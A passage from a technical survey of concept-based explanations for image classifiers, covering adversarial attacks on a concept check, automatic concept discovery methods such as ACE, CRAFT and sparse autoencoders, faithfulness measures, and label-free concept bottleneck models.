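The numbers are averages with standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, the change needed to pass the concept check was about 17 times as large as the change needed to alter the class alone, and about 15 times as large as the change needed to pass the check based on corrected probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, the factors were about 12 and 6. There are no such results for CIFAR-100, where the ordinary attacks had already got past the check about half the time.

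People could usually see these larger changes. Nanda and colleagues showed 25 workers 50 altered CIFAR-10 images and the 50 originals, mixed together and one at a time, and asked whether each had been altered. The workers judged 85.0% of the images correctly when the attack also had to pass the check, and 49.8% when it only had to change the class. When other workers saw the original and the altered image side by side, the figures were 95.7% and 58.8%. The 85.0% includes originals that workers recognised as unaltered, so it is not the share of attacks they noticed. Visible changes also help only if somebody looks at the images, which an automatic check is meant to make unnecessary.

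The size of the change needed varies widely between images. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation exceeds the average. An attacker who can choose the image would choose one that needs little change.

### Whether this was a sufficient test

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. The modified attack is adaptive because it uses full knowledge of the network and targets the check directly. However, one adaptive attack is no longer enough to establish that a defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences. The developers of almost all of these defences had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the developers had used.

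They recommend attacking the whole defence at once, trying substantially different methods, repeating the search from several starting points and checking that it has run long enough. They also warn against attacks whose goal is a poor measure of success. Nanda and colleagues report one attack method, and its goal may have this flaw. As printed, the attack moves the class away from the correct one and the concepts towards those of the currently predicted class. At the start, the predicted class is still the correct one, so the two aims seem to conflict.

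The average of 5.31 is therefore the change that this attack needed. A better attack might need less, because the class layer and the detector work from the same activations. An alteration that gave a cat photograph the activations of an ordinary dog would change the class and all the concepts together. Tramèr and colleagues found that imitating a normal image's activations in this way got past many methods for detecting adversarial examples.

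There appears to be no published replication of the check. The nearest independent evidence comes from networks that use output codes instead of ordinary class scores. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of several defences, explains why people expected these networks to resist attack. If the codewords are far apart, an attacker has to change many outputs at once, which should take a larger alteration. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports that its version correctly classified up to 17.4 percentage points more of the altered CIFAR-10 images than an earlier code-based defence by Verma and Swami.

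That earlier defence was one of the thirteen. Its developers had reported 57% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to under 5% with alterations of the same size. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion with their own attack, which succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images at its strongest setting. They could also make the network highly confident in the wrong class, so checking for low confidence would not have detected the altered images. Researchers have continued to propose such codes as a defence, for example in *Contrastive ECOC* (2025).

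None of these attacks had to get past a check that requires a complete match, as Nanda and colleagues' does with a threshold of 1.0. Tramèr and colleagues suggest almost the same check in an exercise for readers, which asks whether a code-based network would become more robust if it rejected every input whose outputs didn't all match one codeword. They note that this would lower the network's accuracy, but they leave open whether it would make the network more robust.

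## Concepts found or labelled by machines

Machine-checkable concepts need no annotators, but people cannot tell whether a photograph shows "dog/truck". Other methods also use software instead of annotators, but aim for concepts that people can recognise.

An annotator chooses the concepts and decides which inputs show each one. Software can do either job or both, and the table shows what people still have to do in each case.

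| Approach | Who chooses the concepts? | Who decides where they are present? | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | People | People | Both jobs |
| Discovery from activations | An algorithm | The same algorithm | Naming the concepts |
| Discovery with automatic names | An algorithm | The same algorithm | Checking the names |
| Machine labels for a human list | People | An image-text model | Writing the list and checking the labels |
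| Machine list and machine labels | A language model | An image-text model | Checking the list and the labels |

A language model can also suggest which concepts belong to which class, so it could draft the list that an automatic check needs, though people would still have to approve the list.

### Grouping pieces of images

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced ACE, an early method for discovering concepts, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE cuts photographs of one class, such as zebras, into segments of several sizes. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and runs it through the network. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activations, so one group might contain patches of stripes and another patches of grass. ACE discards unrepresentative groups, such as those whose segments all come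 from one photograph, and computes a TCAV score for each remaining group.

The groups have no names until a person looks at a few segments from each and recognises what they share, such as stripes. This takes much less work than collecting examples for every concept, and it can reveal a concept nobody had thought to test.

However, the groups depend partly on how ACE prepares the segments. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) points out that resizing the segments and filling the space around them with grey distorts their proportions and adds noise, so the network may be responding to the filling. ACE also assigns each segment to only one group, so a patch with both stripes and grass has to count as one or the other.

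### Measuring whether the concepts are enough

An analyst could find ten concepts with high TCAV scores that together explain little of a network's behaviour. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available. They replace a layer's activations with numbers for how strongly each concept is present. A small additional network converts these numbers back into activations, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from them. The completeness score is

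$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

Suppose a network that distinguishes 50 animals is right 90% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 79% of the time. Guessing would be right 2% of the time, so the completeness is (0.79 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.88.

A set of concepts can score zero even if it lacks only one. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is independently present half the time. Knowing all but one of the concepts predicts the answer no better than guessing. TCAV can also miss the concepts in this case, because adding one raises the network's score for "yes" in some images and lowers it in others.

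Yeh and colleagues discover concepts by searching for the directions in the activations that give the highest accuracy. They also reward directions that lie close to a group of real image patches and penalise directions that resemble one another, so that people can recognise the concepts and tell them apart.

They then divide the completeness score among the concepts with a method called ConceptSHAP. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly between participants. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the importance of concept $i$ is

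$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

The importance of concept $i$ is the average gain in completeness from adding it, over every possible order of adding the concepts. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, a mane alone 0.4 and both together 0.8. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their importance is 0.5. The mane adds 0.4 or 0.2, so its importance is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the completeness of both concepts together.

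In a test with artificial pictures, only five of 15 shapes affected the correct answers. Participants looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept and picked the shape they had in common. They found all five shapes with Yeh's method and an average of 3.0 with a version of ACE, though only eight people tested each method. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, Yeh's method found a grass texture that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

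Yeh and colleagues also found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with a completeness of 0.97. Phrases typical of one concept contained words such as "worst" and "awful". When the researchers added five such phrases to the end of each test review, the average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from another negative concept, with words such as "not" and "too", lowered it only to 0.364, although that concept was slightly more important by the ConceptSHAP measure. A concept that contributes more to completeness can therefore have a smaller effect on predictions.

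### Splitting activations into parts

Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), allow one piece of an image to contain several concepts. They take rectangular crops, which need no grey filling, and put the activations for each crop in one row of a table $A$. They then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to $A$:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ holds the activations typical of one concept, and each row of $U$ holds the amount of every concept in one crop. This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Because neither matrix has negative entries, concepts cannot cancel each other out.

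Suppose "stripes" has the activations (2, 0, 1) and "grass" has (0, 3, 1). A crop with the activations (1, 3, 1.5) then contains half a unit of stripes and one unit of grass. ACE would have to put this crop in a single group.

If a concept is hard to recognise, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer to split the concept into simpler ones. CRAFT measures each concept's importance by randomly varying the amount of each concept and recording how much the class score changes. This can detect an effect that a gradient misses, as in the earlier example where a zebra score stays flat until most of the stripes are gone.

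Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers on new images. On a biased husky-and-wolf classifier, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations scored 95.5% in the last of three sessions, against 72.7% for ACE, 84.1% for the best heat map and 62.9% without explanations. On two similar species of fox, participants scored 49.4% with CRAFT and 58.8% without explanations. Discovered concepts can expose a crude shortcut, such as reliance on the background, but they did not help with finer distinctions.

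### Segments that people recognise

Grobrügge and colleagues designed HU-MCD to find concepts that people can identify more easily. It replaces ACE's segments with those of the Segment Anything Model, a general tool that outlines objects and their parts. HU-MCD passes each outline through the network along with the image and ignores activations that come only from outside the outline, instead of filling the surroundings with grey. It then groups the segments and represents each concept by several directions in the activations instead of one.

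In a study of HU-MCD, 41 people saw a photograph with one region highlighted and had to pick the matching group of example segments from five. They were right 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD, the method HU-MCD builds on. These scores are somewhat generous because people could choose up to three groups. Participants said they recognised 67.1% of HU-MCD's concepts, 45.7% of ACE's and 50.3% of MCD's, so even with the best method they did not recognise about a third of the concepts.

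One of the concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. An annotator describing frogs would probably not have listed hands. Similarly, nobody had outlined some of the concepts that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found in their classifier.

Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to the Segment Anything Model's training on human-drawn outlines. HU-MCD therefore still depends on human annotation, but annotators did that work once for a general tool and don't need to repeat it for each network.

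### Sparse autoencoders and automatic names

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one input. Researchers call each number in the list a feature. In a standard version, the autoencoder turns activations $h$ into features $z$ and back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \max(0, Eh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b'$$

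Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $b'$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term keeps the approximation close to the original, and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining feature represents one recognisable thing.

An autoencoder can have thousands of features, which is too many for a person to name. Researchers therefore often show a language model the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to name what those inputs have in common. They can test the name by having a model predict, from the name alone, which new inputs will activate the feature.

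A name can fit the images that activate a feature most strongly and still be wrong. If the top ten images all show zebras, "stripes", "zebra" and "black and white" fit equally well. Telling these names apart would take images such as striped sofas, brown zebras and chessboards, which the language model may not be given. A check for "stripes" would then depend on a guess about what the feature represents.

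### Testing whether concepts explain the prediction

Even a concept that everyone recognises may not explain a network's prediction. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Many researchers test faithfulness by deleting a concept from an image and checking whether the prediction changes. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider such tests unreliable because the deletion may not remove the concept cleanly and may produce an image unlike any the network was trained on.

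Their own measure, SURF, checks whether a user could work out the network's class scores from the explanation. It multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by the concept's importance for a class and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. SURF compares these sums with the network's scores for every class, not only the predicted one. It also converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives zebra, horse and dog probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the explanation gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the error is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

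To test the SURF measure, Kumar and Ahuja built one explanation that is perfect by construction, using the network's own final weights, and another from random concepts. SURF gave the perfect explanation an error of 0 and the random one an error of 0.883. The accuracy measure based on Yeh's completeness score ranked them in the wrong order, with 9.0% for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the random one. A high completeness score, such as the 0.97 for film reviews, may therefore be due in large part to the additional network that converts concepts back into activations.

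Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven discovery methods on a network that classifies photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. The table shows six of these methods. ICE is a factorisation method that came before CRAFT.

| Method | Explanation gives the network's top class | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
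| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Most methods reproduce the network's top class almost every time but get its probabilities badly wrong. Agreement on the top class is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation with the right concepts and random importances still reached 97.5% agreement. The sparse autoencoder did best, but Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

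SURF is a strict test for most of these methods, which find concepts in photographs of one class and do poorly when SURF applies those concepts to photographs of other classes. This weakness matters because a check should show why the network chose "zebra" over "horse", which also depends on the score for "horse". It might not matter to someone who only wants to know what supports "zebra". SURF works only at a network's last layer and does not measure whether people understand the concepts.

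On the benchmark, Kumar and Ahuja also found that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both methods used few concepts. With more concepts, MCD was more faithful, although people had found its concepts much harder to tell apart. These results qualify the claim by Grobrügge and colleagues, based on deletion tests, that HU-MCD is the more faithful method.

### Machine labels, step by step

Discovery methods start with the network's activations and name the concepts afterwards, whereas the model described in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) starts with named concepts. It replaces human annotators both in choosing the concepts and in labelling examples with them.

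First, a language model lists features that help recognise each class, such as "black and white stripes" for a zebra. Software then removes duplicates and phrases too close to a class name, which also excludes concepts like "cat-like".

Next, an image-text model, usually CLIP, scores every training image for every phrase. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their captions. CLIP converts an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching images and captions close together. The score is the dot product of the two lists. If a photograph becomes (0.6, 0.8), "striped" becomes (0.8, 0.6) and "has wheels" becomes (0.8, −0.6), the photograph scores 0.96 for "striped" and 0 for "has wheels". Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and the scores are usually much closer together.

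The third step adds a layer to an existing image network, with one unit per concept. Training adjusts each unit until its outputs across the images follow CLIP's scores for that concept. Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the class from these units, using only a few concepts for each class.

CLIP can produce the 1.3 million bird labels without the hundreds of hours of work that people would need. But it scores how similar the whole image is to a concept, rather than giving a yes or no. A close-up of a horse's head may get a high score for "hooves" because captions often mention horses and hooves together. A class-level table would contain the same mistake, but anyone could see where the label came from.

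Image-text models can also supply concepts for formal checks. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, translate an image classifier's activations into CLIP embeddings. They can then write rules in words, such as that anything classified as a truck must show "metallic" more strongly than "ears", and use software to prove or refute them for whole ranges of activations. Each concept needs only a phrase, rather than the trained probe that Dankworth and Schwalbe's rules for traffic signs require. However, a proof about "metallic" covers only what CLIP associates with that word, and only as far as the translation is accurate.

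### Robots with a known rule

Real photographs make it hard to tell whether a bottleneck fails because of its design, its list of concepts or its labels. *Measuring What Matters* separates these causes with computer-generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. A known rule determines each robot's type from body parts such as its head, feet and knees.

An ordinary concept bottleneck was 84.5% accurate with the true concepts from the rule and 77.6% accurate with "discovered" concepts. The "discovered" concepts represent what annotators might list after seeing a limited sample, and were not found by an algorithm. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the annotators' list has a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training data. Four more shapes appear only in the test, on 40% of the robots. All six foot concepts are absent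 for these robots, so the concepts do not indicate whether their feet are pointy.

Correcting the concepts by hand could not solve this problem. With every discovered concept corrected, the bottleneck was right for 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet. Three newer designs can also use information from outside the concept list, but even with perfect corrections, none was more accurate than an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%.

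The study then used machines to choose or label the concepts. The table shows the bottleneck's accuracy before correction and after correcting all the concepts that the study's procedure selected. The last three rows use the label-free design.

| Concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list, correct labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
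| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With machine-made labels, the correct concept values made the predictions worse. In the third row, accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing between the two types.

To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's own concept scores to "yes" or "no" and fed them back in. Rounding left the model's answer for every concept unchanged, yet accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 percentage points with CLIP's labels, compared with 14.7 when the researchers entered the true values. Most of the drop therefore came from replacing the exact scores, which means the models had relied on concept leakage.

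The researchers found the same pattern with models that recognise melanoma in real skin images. A bottleneck trained on seven concepts labelled by clinicians improved from 69.0% to 83.8% when they corrected all its concepts. The label-free model started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8% when they corrected every concept. On 25 bird species, full correction raised the human-labelled model from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free one from 84.8% to 44.5%, though this result comes from a single run.

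In the uncorrected bird figures, the human-labelled model had to learn from noisy labels for individual photographs and was less than half as accurate as the label-free model. The label-free model is clearly better for someone who only wants the species, but its leakage makes it less useful for checking a prediction.

Concepts are easier to automate when a program can verify them. The study's other task was to decide whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid, using 27 concepts such as "row 5 contains every digit once". A program can compute the right answer for each, so nobody has to label anything. Few concepts in photographs are this easy to verify. With a target of 99% accuracy on the grids it decided, the bottleneck could decide 79.8% of all grids without help, compared with 2.6% for a network without concepts. When the images were less legible, its share fell to 58.8%, because small errors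 add up. If each of the 27 concepts is wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 24% of grids have at least one wrong concept. At a 3% error rate, about 56% do.

### A blind spot in both models

An automatic check inherits the errors of the model that labels its concepts. As with machine-checkable concepts, the check is weakest when the labelling model and the network being checked both misread the same thing in an image.

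For example, some of the robots have knees, but these are barely visible in the small images the bottleneck receives, and its detector is right about them only half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that accepts images, to correct the concepts from larger pictures, but it was also right about knees only half the time.

Average accuracy did not reveal this. The language model judged about 80% of all concepts correctly, and so did a simulated human expert whose mistakes were spread evenly over the concepts. Yet the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement possible with perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. Knees needed correcting most often. Across 1,000 robots, the expert would give about 200 wrong answers about knees and the language model about 500, as many as the detector it was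 supposed to correct.

To confirm the cause, the researchers swapped only the language model's and the expert's answers about knees. With the true concepts and at most one correction per robot, accuracy with the language model rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy with the expert fell from 88.6% to 84.0%.

Removing the difficult concept, knees, did not help much either. The bottleneck became more accurate before correction, because it no longer relied on an unreliable detector, but correcting every concept then improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, instead of about 8. This is a drawback of the suggestions by Nanda and Ramaswamy to drop concepts that a network detects poorly, since a person's knowledge may be most useful for those concepts.

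A bias that both models share is worse than guessing, because two models that guess independently still disagree half the time. For example, if a wolf classifier and an image-text model have both learned to associate wolves with snow, the image-text model might give a husky in snow high scores for "wolf-like muzzle" and "wild animal", which would support the classifier's wrong prediction of "wolf".

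The 80% figure measures agreement with a known rule in artificial images, so agreement with human annotators on real photographs could be higher or lower. A stronger language model might also detect the knees. People miss concepts too, as Ramaswamy's online workers did, so their labels are not a perfect standard. But a single average can hide a concept that the labelling model labels no better than chance.

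People can find such failures with far less work than full annotation if they test each concept separately. On 30 images, half with the concept and half without, random guessing gets about 15 right and a model that is 80% accurate gets about 24, a difference that is usually large enough to tell them apart. Testing the 12 concepts on the annotators' list this way takes 360 labels, or half an hour at five seconds each. The sample should include unusual combinations, such as huskies in snow and wolves on grass, because ordinary photographs would not reveal that both models depend on the background.
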